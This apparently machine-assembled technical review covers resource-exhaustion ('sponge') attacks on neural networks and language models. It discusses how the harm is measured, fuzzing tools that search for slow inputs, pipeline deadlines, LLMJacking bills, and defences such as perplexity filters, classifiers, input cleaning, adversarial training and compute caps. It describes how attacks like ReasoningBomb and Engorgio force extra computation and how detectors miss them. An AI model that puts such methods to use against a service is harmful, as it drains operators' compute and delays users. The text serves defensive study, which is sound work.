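| SkipNet, CIFAR-10 | 31% | 25% | 14% |
| BlockDrop, CIFAR-10 | 38% | 18% | 10% |
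| RaNet, CIFAR-100 | 182% | 40% | 51% |
| DeepShallow, CIFAR-100 | 158% | 134% | 103% |
| DeepShallow, house numbers | 228% | 210% | 76% |

Running time always rose less than the number of operations, and the ratio between the two increases varied widely. An older tool's pictures for RaNet needed fewer extra operations than DeepPerform's (134%) but took more extra time on the ordinary processor (72%). A team that ranked the two sets by operations would have misjudged which one caused the greater slowdown on that processor.

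### Choosing the comparison

The amplification factor is normally the work a hostile input causes divided by the median work for comparable ordinary inputs. But when the attacker has altered an ordinary photograph, Gu and colleagues compare the altered version with the original.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hostile request takes 600 milliseconds.

| Compared with | Ordinary time | Ratio |
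|---|---|---|
| One very short request, picked by hand | 10 ms | 60 |
| The median of similar requests | 120 ms | 5 |
| The p99 latency of similar requests | 400 ms | 1.5 |

The amplification factor is 5. Using the hand-picked request overstates the attack's strength by a factor of twelve. The ratio of 1.5 leaves little room for a limit that stops the hostile request without also stopping the slowest legitimate ones.

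A bad comparison can also hide an attack. If a hostile prompt makes a model write 8,000 tokens and the team compares it with ordinary requests that also produced 8,000 tokens, the factor is about 1. Gu and colleagues therefore rule out matching ordinary requests to hostile ones on any quantity the attack changes.

A team should report absolute figures alongside ratios. In the study of spiking networks, the model with the smallest ratio (1.09) under a fixed change to every input had the largest absolute increase, an estimated 808 microjoules per input. At one input per second, that is about 25.5 kilojoules a year, roughly half the energy in a full phone battery. If the ordinary count is zero, as when a detector normally finds nothing, the ratio is undefined, so the team can report only the increase.

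Chen and colleagues ran each test picture at least ten times, which helps with measurement noise. Repeated timings of one picture show how much the timing itself varies, but not how much the attack's effect varies from picture to picture, so ten pictures timed ten times each are still a sample of ten.

On a shared server, the team should compare whole runs of traffic with and without hostile requests, recording other customers' p99 latency and the number of useful requests completed. For a system with deadlines, Gu and colleagues prefer to measure the increase in the share of missed deadlines rather than the ratio. A well-built system normally misses almost none, so a few extra misses can produce a huge ratio.

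### Searching for slow inputs before release

Ordinary traffic may never contain the inputs that cause the most work, so several tools search for them. SlowFuzz repeatedly alters inputs to a program and keeps those that make it do more work. Its most striking find was in the decompression program bzip2, which normally took about 0.0006 seconds to unpack a compressed file of at most 250 bytes. SlowFuzz found files within that limit that took around 0.2 seconds, about 300 times as long.

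It also produced 6,201 valid regular expressions that slowed down a widely used matcher. For 765 of them, matching time grew faster than quadratically, and for another 78 it grew exponentially. The tool wrote these patterns itself, which outsiders can do only where a service accepts patterns from them. When the tool was given 25 patterns from real web filters and could change only the text being matched, it slowed matching by 8% to 25%.

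A newer tool looks for work that is hard to see in the source code. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ShadowProbe*, give the example of a Python loop that removes one character at a time from the front of a text. Each removal looks trivial, but Python copies the rest of the text every time. For *n* characters:

characters copied = (*n* − 1) + (*n* − 2) + … + 1 = *n*(*n* − 1) ÷ 2

A text of 10,000 characters therefore leads to about 50 million copies. ShadowProbe scans a project for loops that call such operations, has a language model write test inputs of increasing size, and times the function on them. A single slow run could be noise, so the tool measures how the running time grows with input size.

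Xie and colleagues ran it on five large projects, including the standard versions of Python and Java and the language-model server vLLM. It reported 162 previously unknown flaws. Maintainers have confirmed 84 and fixed 41 of those. However, the paper counts as a flaw any function whose running time grows faster than its input, whether or not data from outsiders can reach it. Each team still has to work out which of these functions an attacker could use.

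For neural networks, DeepPerform trains a second network to make small changes to ordinary pictures so that the tested network does more work. The largest increase in operations for a single picture was 552%, to 6.5 times the original. Once trained, the tool makes a test picture in 6 to 10 milliseconds, while the older tool took 28 to 177 seconds. Training also takes time, so DeepPerform is faster overall only for a team that needs more than about 200 pictures.

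Chen and colleagues also tried randomly altered pictures on a Samsung phone. A charge that was enough for 10,000 ordinary pictures lasted for 3,576 to 6,332 altered ones, depending on the network, which is an energy amplification factor of about 1.6 to 2.8. A test like this takes an afternoon, needs no special equipment, and includes everything that uses the battery.

### The slowest input found is not the worst case

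The true worst case is known for simple sorting programs, so SlowFuzz's results on them show how far a search can fall short. After a million attempts on 64-byte inputs, it reached 84% of the worst case for quicksort and 85% for insertion sort. It did much worse on PHP's hash table, finding 20 of a possible 64 colliding keys (31%) after about 40 hours. Anyone who understands that hash function can work out a full set of collisions directly.

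The result also depends on when the search stops. SlowFuzz found nothing unusual in its first hour on bzip2, but six minutes later it had found a file that took 0.1 seconds to process. The choice of tool matters too, and which tool finds the slower input can depend on how much the picture is allowed to change. On RaNet, under one limit, DeepPerform's slowest picture increased the time on an ordinary processor by 624%, compared with 1,654% for the older tool. Under a different limit, the increases were 1,313% for DeepPerform and 370% for the older tool.

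A search can prove that a problem exists, but finding nothing doesn't prove that there is none. An upper bound has to come from analysis. For example, 10,000 colliding keys can cause at most 50 million comparisons, and a network can do no more work than running all its layers requires. A bound on *time* is harder to establish. Gu and colleagues point out that it has to cover every permitted input and every state of the software, scheduler and hardware, which is especially difficult on graphics processors, where programs compete for memory and clock speeds change. A team that has only searched should say how long it searched and with which tool.

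### From one stage to the whole system

An attack usually slows one stage, while the others take as long as before. Suppose a request normally takes time *T*, and a stage accounts for a share *f* of it. That stage takes *fT* and the rest takes (1 − *f*)*T*. If an attack makes the stage take *A* times as long, the total becomes:

(1 − *f*)*T* + *AfT* = *T* × [1 + *f*(*A* − 1)]

The end-to-end slowdown is therefore 1 + *f*(*A* − 1). Gu and colleagues apply this to SlowTrack, the attack that fills a tracker with false objects. Its average slowdown was 453.8 for the tracking stage and 28.4 for the whole pipeline:

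*f* = (28.4 − 1) ÷ (453.8 − 1) ≈ 0.06

Tracking normally takes about 6% of the pipeline's time, so making that stage hundreds of times slower made the whole pipeline only 28 times slower.

The 6% figure is a rough average because it comes from dividing averages over very different systems. Ma and colleagues' results for the pedestrian videos on one graphics card imply a share of about 5% for the tracker ByteTrack and 42% for the tracker BoT-SORT. Operators should use the share measured on their own system.

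A deadline *D* turns the formula into a test. The system misses the deadline if the new total is longer than *D*, which happens when:

*A* > 1 + (*D* ÷ *T* − 1) ÷ *f*

If the pipeline normally takes 40 milliseconds and tracking accounts for 6% of that, tracking takes 2.4 milliseconds. A deadline of 100 milliseconds leaves 60 to spare, so tracking can grow to 62.4 milliseconds, or 26 times its normal length, before the system is late. The table gives this threshold for two shares and two deadlines.

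| Tracking's normal share | Deadline of 50 ms | Deadline of 100 ms |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 5.2 | 26 |
| 42% | 1.6 | 4.6 |

Under the tighter deadline, a stage that takes 42% of the time can't double without making the pipeline late. SlowTrack easily exceeds all four thresholds. In the test on a Jetson computer, it added about 137 milliseconds to tracking alone, and the pipeline missed its 50-millisecond deadline on every frame.

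The formula assumes that the stages run one after another and nothing else changes. If two stages run at the same time, extra work in the shorter one may add no delay until it takes longer than the other. If they share a processor, the slowed stage can hold up the other, making the total grow by more than the formula predicts.

### Limits, queues and late results

Existing limits can stop an attack before it reaches the threshold. If a detector can pass on at most 8,000 candidate boxes and the next stage can process that many in time, no picture will make that stage miss its deadline. A limit can also replace a delay with another kind of failure. A language model that stops at its token limit responds on time but may leave the answer unfinished. A team that measures only latency will miss such failures, so it should also count cut-off answers, dropped frames and refused requests.

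Queues can turn a small delay into a long one. Suppose a camera delivers 30 frames per second, and a ten-second attack raises the processing time per frame from 15 to 40 milliseconds. The frames from those ten seconds now need 12 seconds of processing. If the system processes every frame in order, it is two seconds behind when the attack ends and needs another 3.6 seconds to catch up. If it always skips to the newest frame, it never falls far behind, but it loses one frame in six during the attack.

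On a shared server, the effect of extra work depends on how busy the server already is. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, with one server and random arrivals:

average response time = processing time ÷ (1 − share of capacity in use)

Doubling the load from 40% to 80% of capacity triples the response time, while doubling it from 48% to 96% multiplies the response time by 13. Gu and colleagues report a similar effect in GateDrain, an attack on cameras that send difficult pictures to a shared cloud service. The attack multiplied demand on the service by only 2.16, but when the service was already near capacity, it multiplied p99 latency for other users by between 2.26 and 12.8, depending on how their requests arrived.

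The harm also depends on what the system does with a late result. A car may crash if it keeps driving on old information, but it will only get stuck if it stops safely when its vision falls behind. It is hard to estimate how often such delays cause crashes, even in a simulator. Ma and colleagues give the crash rate for their SlowTrack attack as about 95% in their abstract but 70% in their introduction.

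### What an attack costs, and who pays

Most studies report only how much the victim's work increases. Gu and colleagues argue that the attacker's spending belongs beside it, divided into the one-time cost of developing the attack and the cost of each attempt, including failed ones:

attacker's cost per success = (development cost ÷ number of successes) + (cost per attempt ÷ success rate)

Suppose an attack costs $500 to develop, each attempt costs one cent, and a quarter of the attempts succeed. Each success costs the victim an extra ten cents. After 1,000 successes, the attacker has paid an average of 54 cents per success, more than five times the victim's loss. After 100,000, the average falls to 4.5 cents, less than half the victim's loss. A reusable attack might therefore pay off, but an attack that works only once or only on one input rarely does.

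This comparison matters less when safety is at stake, because someone who wants to delay one vehicle at one junction may be willing to spend far more than the wasted computation is worth.

A service's price plan determines who pays for the extra computation. Ni, Peng and colleagues (2026) expect the attack they describe in *Multimodal Resource-Exhaustion Attacks on Vision-Language Models via Joint Pixel-Prompt Optimization* to matter most where customers don't pay the full cost of each request. If a service charges for everything a customer uses, they write, the attack may mainly increase the attacker's own bill.

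| How the request reaches the model | Who pays for the extra tokens |
|---|---|
| The attacker's own account, charged per token | The attacker |
| A free or flat-rate plan | The service provider |
| A public application that buys tokens from a provider | The application's owner |
| A planted document or tool that an innocent user's agent reads | The user or the application's owner |

Per-token pricing protects a provider's income but not its customers' waiting times, since a paid request takes up shared memory just like a free one. It also doesn't protect an application that lets the public use its account. Ordinary websites have no equivalent, since visitors pay nothing to submit a form that takes minutes to process.

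### Evidence of use outside research

There are reports of real attacks on conventional software, but they offer little evidence. Petsios writes, without citing a source, that attackers used hash collisions against PHP, Python and Ruby applications in 2011. For similar attacks in 2015, the paper cites an entry in the bug tracker of Debian, a version of Linux, but the entry may describe the flaw rather than an incident. The paper also lists a 2016 outage of Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, as a case of worst-case behaviour taking down an entire website. Like Cloudflare's outage, that is evidence that slow inputs can do serious damage, but not that anyone sent them on purpose.

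The evidence on sponge examples comes from researchers' own tests, some of which involved commercial services, including Microsoft's translator. Gu and colleagues list how each attack on vision systems was tested: on models, on timed hardware, in driving simulators and, in one case, on a vehicle testbed. In the testbed study, false data sent between cooperating cars increased latency more than 90-fold, to over three seconds per frame. Another team projected patterns onto real surfaces and reported an average delay of 2.5 seconds, but the resulting collisions took place in a simulator. None of the listed attacks had a full road test.

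A survey of research papers can't settle whether criminals use sponge examples, because it doesn't record crimes. Victims might not recognise the attacks. Gu and colleagues note that a crowded street or a hard mathematics problem can cause as much work as a hostile input, and some attacks leave the answer unchanged. An operator who sees only slow service or a high bill may never look for the input that caused it.

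### Large bills from stolen accounts

Criminals do run up large AI bills another way, by stealing and reselling access to language models, a practice described in Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026). Google's security company Mandiant dealt with several such incidents in 2026, at companies in finance, retail, technology and transport. *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes Mandiant's findings that fraudulent charges passed $100,000 in a single day in some incidents and reached a total of $1 million at some organisations before they cut off the thieves' access.

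The thieves usually start with a stolen or exposed key, the secret code a program uses to identify its owner's account. They or their partners then sell access through a relay that passes customers' requests to the victim's account. Antipov (2026) reports in *Полмиллиона запросов за 8 часов* ("Half a million requests in eight hours") that sellers offered unlimited use for $60. Half a million requests in eight hours is about 17 per second.

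These requests don't need to take an unusual amount of computation. The buyers want useful answers, and the bill grows because they send so many requests. The thieves earn money from each sale, whereas the sender of a sponge example gains nothing except the victim's loss. This may be one reason account theft has become a business.

An operator with an unexpected bill can tell the two patterns apart by splitting the increase, provided that prices haven't changed:

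increase in bill = increase in number of requests × increase in average cost per request

If the bill and the number of requests are both 50 times their usual size, the cost per request hasn't changed, and the operator should first check for a stolen key. If the number of requests is normal but each one costs 50 times as much, the operator should look at what the requests contain and how many tokens or model calls each one used. A faulty agent or a new group of customers with harder questions can also raise the cost per request, so the increase alone doesn't prove an attack.

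## Filtering inputs and training models to resist

A defender can try to detect and reject hostile inputs, or train the model so that they have less effect. Liu and colleagues treat detection as a statistical test and show that an ideal detector makes fewer errors the more hostile and ordinary traffic differ, in either prompts or outputs. But an attack that uses a lot of computation can look like a hard but legitimate request, such as a competition mathematics problem.

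### False alarms when attacks are rare

Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, and a hostile request takes 20 times as much computation as an ordinary one. Suppose also that a filter flags 90% of hostile requests and mistakenly flags 1% of honest ones.

| | Rare attacks | Frequent attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile requests per day | 100 | 10,000 |
| Hostile requests flagged | 90 | 9,000 |
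| Honest requests flagged | 9,999 | 9,900 |
| Hostile share of all flagged requests | 0.9% | 48% |
| Computation spent on hostile requests without a filter | 0.2% | 17% |

When attacks are rare, the filter rejects about 10,000 legitimate requests a day and saves less than 0.2% of the computation, so the service would be better off without it. When attacks are frequent, the same filter saves about 15% of the computation, which might justify the false alarms.

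The average false-alarm rate also doesn't show which honest requests are flagged most often. Suppose the rate is 1%, and 2% of honest requests are hard. If those hard requests account for half of the false alarms, the filter flags a quarter of them. Giving flagged requests lower priority instead of refusing them reduces the harm to honest users.

### Filters for unnatural text

Some attacks use strings of words that make no sense, and a filter can look for text that a language model finds improbable. The usual measure is perplexity:

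perplexity = 1 ÷ geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to each token

If a model gives four tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/256 and its fourth root is 1/4. The perplexity is 4, as if the model were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Meaningless text can have a perplexity in the thousands. Liu and colleagues note that perplexity filters can be very accurate against attacks such as Engorgio, which produce meaningless text. The filters don't help against a hostile prompt written in normal sentences.

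Filters can also block a lot of harmless text. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a model answer requests it should refuse. With a perplexity filter, six open models fully refused 43 to 45% of safe everyday prompts, compared with 1.6 to 2.8% without a defence. With the same filter, they refused 12 to 20% of a set of safe prompts written to provoke unnecessary refusals. The rate was probably lower because those prompts are tidy sentences, whereas real users send fragments, typing errors and pieces of code.

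A team that tested the filter only on exam questions could easily miss this problem. Well-written exam questions rarely look unnatural, so the filter didn't change accuracy on school mathematics questions for any of the three models that Zhang and colleagues tested on them. They recommend rule-based filters like this one, which they say are often the safest default for general-purpose assistants because they have low overhead and little effect on accuracy. That advice is hard to accept when the filter blocks two in five everyday prompts. A more lenient threshold would block fewer legitimate prompts but let more malicious ones through.

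### Classifiers and activity monitors

A classifier is a model trained to label requests as hostile or ordinary. It can stop a request before the main model does any work if it checks the prompt. Checking the output gives it more evidence, but by then the main model has already done the computation.

Neither kind worked against ReasoningBomb, the puzzle attack by Liu and colleagues. Gu and colleagues report that the detectors in that study missed 99.8% of hostile requests when they inspected prompts, 98.7% when they inspected outputs, and 98.4% when they inspected both. Gu and colleagues see this as a reason to distrust those detectors, but not all future ones.

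Many services already run a classifier that checks for harmful content, but a request can make a model do too much work without asking for anything harmful. Ni and colleagues tested one such classifier, WildGuard, against their attack, which combines an altered picture with a specially written prompt. For each of two target models, they gave it 2,000 hostile prompts and 2,000 ordinary ones. It rejected 1.2% of the hostile prompts for one model and 0.3% for the other, and none of the ordinary ones. WildGuard reads only text, so it could not have detected anything unusual in the pictures.

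Another kind of monitor counts the zeros among a network's internal values and raises an alarm when there are unusually few, the sign of an attack on activation sparsity. Gu and colleagues call this a lightweight signal that works with many network designs. But an ordinary photograph of a white wall or a clear sky may also leave few zeros and trigger a false alarm. On image classifiers, where sponge examples have little effect, refusing such pictures could easily do more harm than the attack. The monitor also needs a baseline from a clean model, as does an energy check on a purchased model.

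### Rewriting text before the model reads it

A defender can rewrite every text, without first deciding whether it is hostile, in the hope of removing whatever makes the network do extra work. Coalson, Ritter and colleagues (2023), in *BERT Lost Patience Won't Be Robust to Adversarial Slowdown*, tested this on language classifiers with early exits. Their attack, WAFFLE, changes words so that the network's predictions stay uncertain and it runs more of its twelve layers. In 84 of the 100 altered texts they examined, a subject no longer agreed with its verb, which suggested that correcting the grammar might help.

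They asked ChatGPT to correct 50 altered texts from each of two tasks: MNLI, which asks how two statements relate, and QQP, which asks whether two questions mean the same thing. They also tried Grammarly, a grammar checker.

| Task | Average exit layer, attacked | After ChatGPT | After Grammarly | Accuracy, attacked | Accuracy after ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 11.5 | 7.5 | 11.5 | 54% | 66% |
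| QQP | 9.6 | 7.1 | 9.5 | 56% | 80% |

(The paper appears to swap the two tasks when it reports the Grammarly results, so the table matches them by their starting exit layers.) On ordinary text, the network saved about half its computation, which corresponds to an average exit near layer 6. ChatGPT therefore recovered roughly two thirds to three quarters of the lost savings. Accuracy improved but stayed well below the network's normal 86% and 92%.

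Rewriting the input takes far more computation than it saves. The attack targets models like the base version of BERT, which has twelve layers and about 110 million weights. A rewriting model with 7 billion weights would need more than 60 times as much computation per token as all twelve layers, and would save only four of them. This defence makes sense only for a system that already rewrites its input for another reason.

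Coalson and colleagues measured how rewriting affects hostile texts, but an operator would have to rewrite ordinary ones too. The jailbreak study included a defence in which a model paraphrases each prompt before answering it. Zhang and colleagues found that this lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 81% to 64% on school mathematics and from 75% to 18% on a test of following precise instructions. A paraphrase can easily lose a detail such as a required word count. Correcting grammar changes the text less and might do less damage.

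### Cleaning and resizing pictures

Small changes to pixels are often easier to remove than changes to words. JPEG compression, for example, describes each small block of a picture as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, then rounds the amount of each pattern. If it rounds to the nearest multiple of 20, an amount of 63 becomes 60 and 7 becomes 0. This removes many faint alterations while keeping strong features.

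DefQ uses this effect to defend against DeepSloth, the attack on early-exit image networks. DefQ's developers measured the patterns DeepSloth typically adds and chose rounding steps that remove them. According to Gu and colleagues, DefQ can run inside a camera's existing JPEG software, and it restored the share of pictures that exit early to at least 85% on three networks. DefQ's developers expected cleaning methods like this to withstand adaptive attacks, but one such attack later defeated twelve standard methods.

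In the EVADE tests, cleaning also brought the number of boxes reported by object detectors back to normal for several attacks. Another method, adaptive resizing, cut the time an attacked YOLOv5 detector spent on non-maximum suppression (NMS) by 90%. A smaller picture limits the damage even if the hostile pattern survives, because YOLO detectors propose candidate boxes in proportion to the picture's area. Halving the width and height leaves a quarter of the candidates and about a sixteenth of the possible pairs for NMS to compare. However, distant pedestrians and cars then cover fewer pixels and are harder to detect.

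### Nine defences and early stopping compared

Ni and colleagues compared ten defences against their joint picture-and-prompt attack and three older attacks that alter only the picture. They used photographs from two collections, five open models that describe pictures, and an output limit of 512 tokens. They ran each hostile input with and without each defence and averaged the reductions in output length, estimated energy and latency.

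Eight of the defences alter the input image: JPEG compression at three quality levels, resizing, two reductions in the number of colour levels, and two kinds of smoothing. The ninth removes repeated phrases and symbols from the prompt. The tenth, early stopping, ends the answer when its words become too repetitive.

| Attack | Average reduction, first nine defences | Reduction, early stopping |
|---|---|---|
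| Joint picture-and-prompt attack | 5.0% | 3.7% |
| NICGSlowDown | 5.7% | 8.3% |
| Verbose Images | 11.7% | 10.8% |
| LingoLoop | 17.5% | 5.7% |

These reductions are tiny compared with the damage. On one of the collections, the joint attack multiplied Qwen2.5-VL's energy use by 5.8, so returning it to normal would require an 83% reduction. The first nine defences reduced that model's energy use by an average of 2.8%.

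A cleaning method that helps one model may not help another. Cutting the picture to 4 bits per colour reduced the work caused by the joint attack by 30.5% on BLIP-2 but by less than 5% on each of the other four models. The attack multiplied BLIP-2's energy use by more than 30, so a cut of that size would still leave it above 20 times normal. One kind of blurring increased the work caused by the attack on BLIP-2 by 9%.

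The percentages also make the joint attack look only slightly harder to stop than NICGSlowDown. On Qwen2.5-VL, NICGSlowDown is much weaker, so a 39% reduction would undo it completely, and a 5% cut removes a larger share of its effect than of the joint attack's.

The early-stopping result is harder to interpret. LingoLoop works by making a model repeat itself, so a rule that looks for repetition should have been most effective against it. But the rule reduced the work LingoLoop created by only 5.7%, about half the reduction for Verbose Images. The rule may have been too lenient, so the test is weak evidence against early stopping in general. But even a strict repetition rule can't stop a long answer that doesn't repeat itself.

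### Training object detectors to resist

In adversarial training, developers repeatedly create hostile inputs for the current version of a model and train it to handle them correctly. *Can't Slow Me Down* adapts this method to attacks that flood an object detector with false objects. These objects appear mostly in the background, where the detector is easiest to fool, so the training focuses on those areas.

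The method also takes account of the hardware. For *C* candidate boxes, the time NMS spends on comparisons grows with *C*², and the time it spends moving data grows with *C*. To meet a deadline, the two together must fit into the time left after the network has run:

*a* × *C*² + *b* × *C* < deadline − network time

Suppose the deadline is 33 milliseconds and the network takes 15. If *a* is one nanosecond and *b* is one microsecond, the detector can process about 3,770 candidate boxes in the remaining 18 milliseconds. The goal of the training is to keep the number of boxes from an attacked picture below the limit for the particular device.

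On a Jetson Orin NX, the trained detector processed 43 frames per second under attack, which is fast enough for ordinary video, while the original processed 13. Faster hardware alone did not solve the problem, since the attacks slowed undefended detectors to below about 30 frames per second even on an A100, a powerful data-centre processor.

The trained detectors were less accurate on ordinary pictures. The table shows their accuracy with and without the Overload attack, on a standard measure where 100 is perfect. VOC and COCO contain everyday photographs, and BDD contains driving scenes.

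| Detector | Pictures | Ordinary, original | Ordinary, trained | Attacked, original | Attacked, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 (small) | VOC | 55.8 | 48.5 | 5.2 | 33.3 |
| | COCO | 36.5 | 25.8 | 4.1 | 18.7 |
| | BDD | 30.4 | 18.3 | 0.4 | 16.8 |
| YOLOv5 (small) | VOC | 73.3 | 68.9 | 4.5 | 53.3 |
| | COCO | 51.3 | 43.6 | 7.9 | 36.7 |
| | BDD | 50.7 | 34.6 | 4.7 | 26.5 |
| YOLOv8 (small) | VOC | 82.5 | 72.6 | 7.7 | 66.5 |
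| | COCO | 57.7 | 45.7 | 20.1 | 42.0 |
| | BDD | 53.4 | 39.3 | 5.7 | 36.0 |

The paper highlights a loss of 4.4 points for YOLOv5 on VOC, where two earlier training methods lost 15.6 and 17.4, but this is the smallest of the nine losses. On driving scenes, the detectors lost 12 to 16 points, or between a quarter and two fifths of their original scores. The speed tests used VOC, so the best-known result comes from the dataset on which the training lowered scores least. A car maker would have to accept a detector that misses more objects on every journey to keep it fast during an attack, which may never happen.

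### Training early-exit networks to resist

Adversarial training can make early-exit networks robust by making them slow. Hong and colleagues found in 2020 that it did not work against DeepSloth. Coalson and colleagues tried it on a language classifier that stops when several exits in a row agree. They attacked a fifth of the training texts and tested the results on two tasks. The table shows the approximate share of the full computation that the network used.

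| Task | Original, ordinary text | Original, attacked text | Trained, ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 76% | 91% | 96% |
| Judging whether a film review is positive | 63% | 92% | 96% |

Once trained, the network hardly ever stopped early, so WAFFLE could no longer slow it down. It did more work on ordinary text than the original network did under attack. Coalson and colleagues then let it stop after fewer exits had agreed on an answer. One version saved 65% of the computation, but it answered yes-or-no questions correctly only 53% of the time, barely better than guessing. The other versions still saved very little.

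A different training method restored the early exits. Gu and colleagues describe a defence against SlowBERT, another attack on language classifiers. Developers train the network on texts with about 20% of the words swapped at random or replaced by synonyms. This training moved the average exit under attack from layer 11.5 back to between 6.1 and 6.4, no later than on ordinary text before the training. It also reduced accuracy on ordinary text by about 8 to 18 percentage points, depending on the task. The two studies used different attacks, so their results don't directly contradict each other.

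That loss of accuracy is unacceptable to many operators. A twelve-layer network that normally stops around layer 6 uses about half of its full computation. Switching off the early exits would roughly double the work, but would avoid the loss of accuracy and leave no savings for an attacker to remove. The trained network is the better choice only where the operator cannot spare the extra computation and will accept less accurate answers.

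### The running cost of a defence

A filter or a second model runs on every request, including legitimate ones. SmoothLLM, one of the jailbreak defences that Zhang and colleagues tested, makes several altered copies of each prompt, runs the model on all of them and combines the results. On Llama-3.1-8B, it raised latency and energy use by more than 400% and lowered accuracy on school mathematics from 81% to 55%. The share of unsafe requests that the model answered fell only from 7.5% to 7.0%, but these requests were plainly worded, and SmoothLLM is designed for more artificial ones.

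SmoothLLM was never meant to stop sponge examples, but a simple calculation shows when any defence against them saves computation. Suppose a share *h* of requests is hostile and each takes *A* times the normal work. Without a defence, the average request takes 1 + *h*(*A* − 1) times the normal work. If a perfect defence removes all the extra work but multiplies the work for every request by *c*, it saves computation only when:

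*h* > (*c* − 1) ÷ (*A* − 1)

If a hostile request takes 20 times as much computation as a normal one, a defence that makes every request take five times as much saves work overall only when more than 21% of requests are hostile. For a defence that adds 25%, the threshold is 1.3%. Real defences miss some attacks, which raises these thresholds.

The WildGuard tests show that even a light check can add more delay than it prevents. Although the classifier ran on its own graphics processor, it lengthened response times by 21 to 24% for ordinary requests and by 27 to 32% for hostile ones. Ni and colleagues also added it to a service that already limited how often each customer could send requests. With the rate limit alone, hostile traffic on one model multiplied ordinary users' p95 latency, the response time that 95% of requests stay within, by 13.1 on one collection of pictures and 16.2 on the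 other. Adding WildGuard raised these factors to 14.5 and 18.0, and they rose on the second model too. The classifier blocked about one more hostile request in a hundred but delayed every request that passed the rate limit.

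## Setting compute budgets

A compute budget stops any request that exceeds a set amount of work, so unlike a filter, it does not depend on detecting whether the request is hostile. The first paper on sponge examples proposed a cut-off of this kind.

Gu and colleagues explain in their survey why this difference matters. Attackers can study a detector's mistakes and design inputs to exploit them, so detectors tend to get worse as attackers adapt. A cap doesn't classify inputs, so attackers can't evade it this way. It does restrict honest users with unusually demanding requests, but the operator can choose the limit to control how many are affected. This argument holds only for the quantity that the cap limits.

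### Choosing the limit

In a hypothetical service, the median answer to a legitimate request is 300 tokens long, and 1% of these answers are longer than 1,200 tokens.

| Output limit, tokens | Maximum amplification factor in output tokens | Honest answers cut off |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 27 | under 1% |
| 1,500 | 5 | under 1% |
| 1,200 | 4 | 1% |
| 300 | 1 | half |

Lowering the output limit from 8,000 to 1,500 removes about four fifths of the output an attacker can force from one request, and leaves more than 99% of answers to legitimate requests uncut. Lowering it further gives little extra protection and soon cuts off many more legitimate answers. On a large service, even a share under 1% could mean thousands of unfinished answers a day, so it is worth checking.

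Choosing a limit is harder when one service does two kinds of work. Suppose the same company also serves mathematicians, and the answers they get have a median length of 4,000 tokens and need a limit of 16,000. For them the maximum factor is 4. If the company applies that limit to everyone, the factor for quick questions rises to 53. Separate limits avoid this, provided a sender can't get the higher one just by asking a question that looks difficult. It is safer to tie the higher limit to a separate product or a paid plan than to the wording of the prompt.

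A road camera will capture only so many cars and pedestrians at once, so a developer can use experience to justify a cap on the number of objects processed. But nobody knows how much reasoning the next legitimate question will need, so Gu and colleagues think caps on reasoning harm honest users more than caps on objects do.

### Where the cap has to act

The work a cap saves depends on whether it limits what enters an expensive stage (an admission cap) or what leaves it (an emission cap). The difference is large for non-maximum suppression (NMS). Suppose an attacked picture produces 20,000 candidate boxes, all so small and scattered that NMS removes none of them.

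| Limit | Comparisons, at most |
|---|---|
| None | about 200 million |
| Report only 300 boxes, after all comparisons | about 200 million |
| Report only 300 boxes, and stop once 300 are found | 6 million |
| Admit only the 1,000 most confident boxes | about 500,000 |

The second and third rows are both emission caps. The third saves work because the program stops once it has kept 300 boxes, each of which needs at most 20,000 comparisons. The YOLO software in the EVADE tests uses the second kind, so its limit on reported objects protects only the next stage.

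When a language model generates text, a cap on output length also caps the work, because stopping after 1,500 tokens means stopping after 1,500 passes. This limit does not cover reading the prompt, which needs a separate admission cap.

A third option is to stop the work when it reaches a time limit. This limits time directly, whatever caused the delay, but some results will be missing. The same YOLO software, for example, can skip the remaining pictures in a batch once it passes a time limit, so one slow picture can leave the pictures after it without results. Capping a count, such as the number of comparisons, doesn't guarantee a time limit, because the same count can take longer on a busy or overheated processor.

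### TrackShield: caps inside a tracker

The best measurements of an admission cap come from object tracking. SlowTrack's false objects can pile up in a tracker's memory even when the number of boxes per frame is limited, so *TrackShield* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) puts the limit inside the tracker.

ByteTrack, the tracker they protected, matches tracks to boxes in three rounds: first the confident boxes, then the doubtful ones, then the tracks it has not yet confirmed. TrackShield caps both sides of every round. The researchers set each cap at about the 99th percentile of what that round received on ordinary frames, which gave:

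24 × 20 + 4 × 19 + 2 × 4 = 564 track-box pairs per frame

The caps are always on. Without them, 1,678 tracks and the detector's maximum of 500 boxes could produce about 839,000 pairs. TrackShield also has an alarm that compares the tracker's counts with their recent normal levels. When the alarm goes off, the tracker accepts at most 15 new tracks per frame. If the alarm persists, TrackShield deletes tracks that look doubtful.

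The table shows the results on a Jetson AGX Orin.

| Input and defence | Average number of tracks | Tracking time | p99 latency, whole pipeline | Frames over 50 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, none | 20.5 | 3.27 ms | 41.4 ms | 0% |
| Ordinary, full defence | 20.5 | 4.35 ms | 42.4 ms | 0% |
| Attack, none | 1,677.7 | 139.90 ms | 190.9 ms | 100% |
| Attack, alarm responses only | 365.0 | 44.18 ms | 94.6 ms | 100% |
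| Attack, caps only | 489.7 | 12.62 ms | 58.4 ms | 79.6% |
| Attack, full defence | 1.8 | 6.27 ms | 48.8 ms | 0.7% |

The caps accounted for most of the reduction in tracking time, cutting it by a factor of 11 on their own. But the pipeline's deadlines are so tight that it still missed most of them until the deletions cut the time further. On six videos where the attack worked, the full defence cut tracking time by factors of 23 to 27.

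The defended tracker ran on time but missed almost every object. During a sustained alarm, TrackShield deletes every new track, including those of real people, so it ended up with 1.8 tracks when an ordinary scene has about 20. In a separate accuracy test under attack, the defended tracker missed 12,047 of the 12,075 true object positions. The undefended one missed 8,263 and also reported 189,508 false ones, so neither output was fit to drive on. The defence does provide a prompt answer, which lets the rest of the vehicle switch to a fallback, such as stopping safely. That works only if a downstream component detects that the answer is bad, and the alarm could supply the signal.

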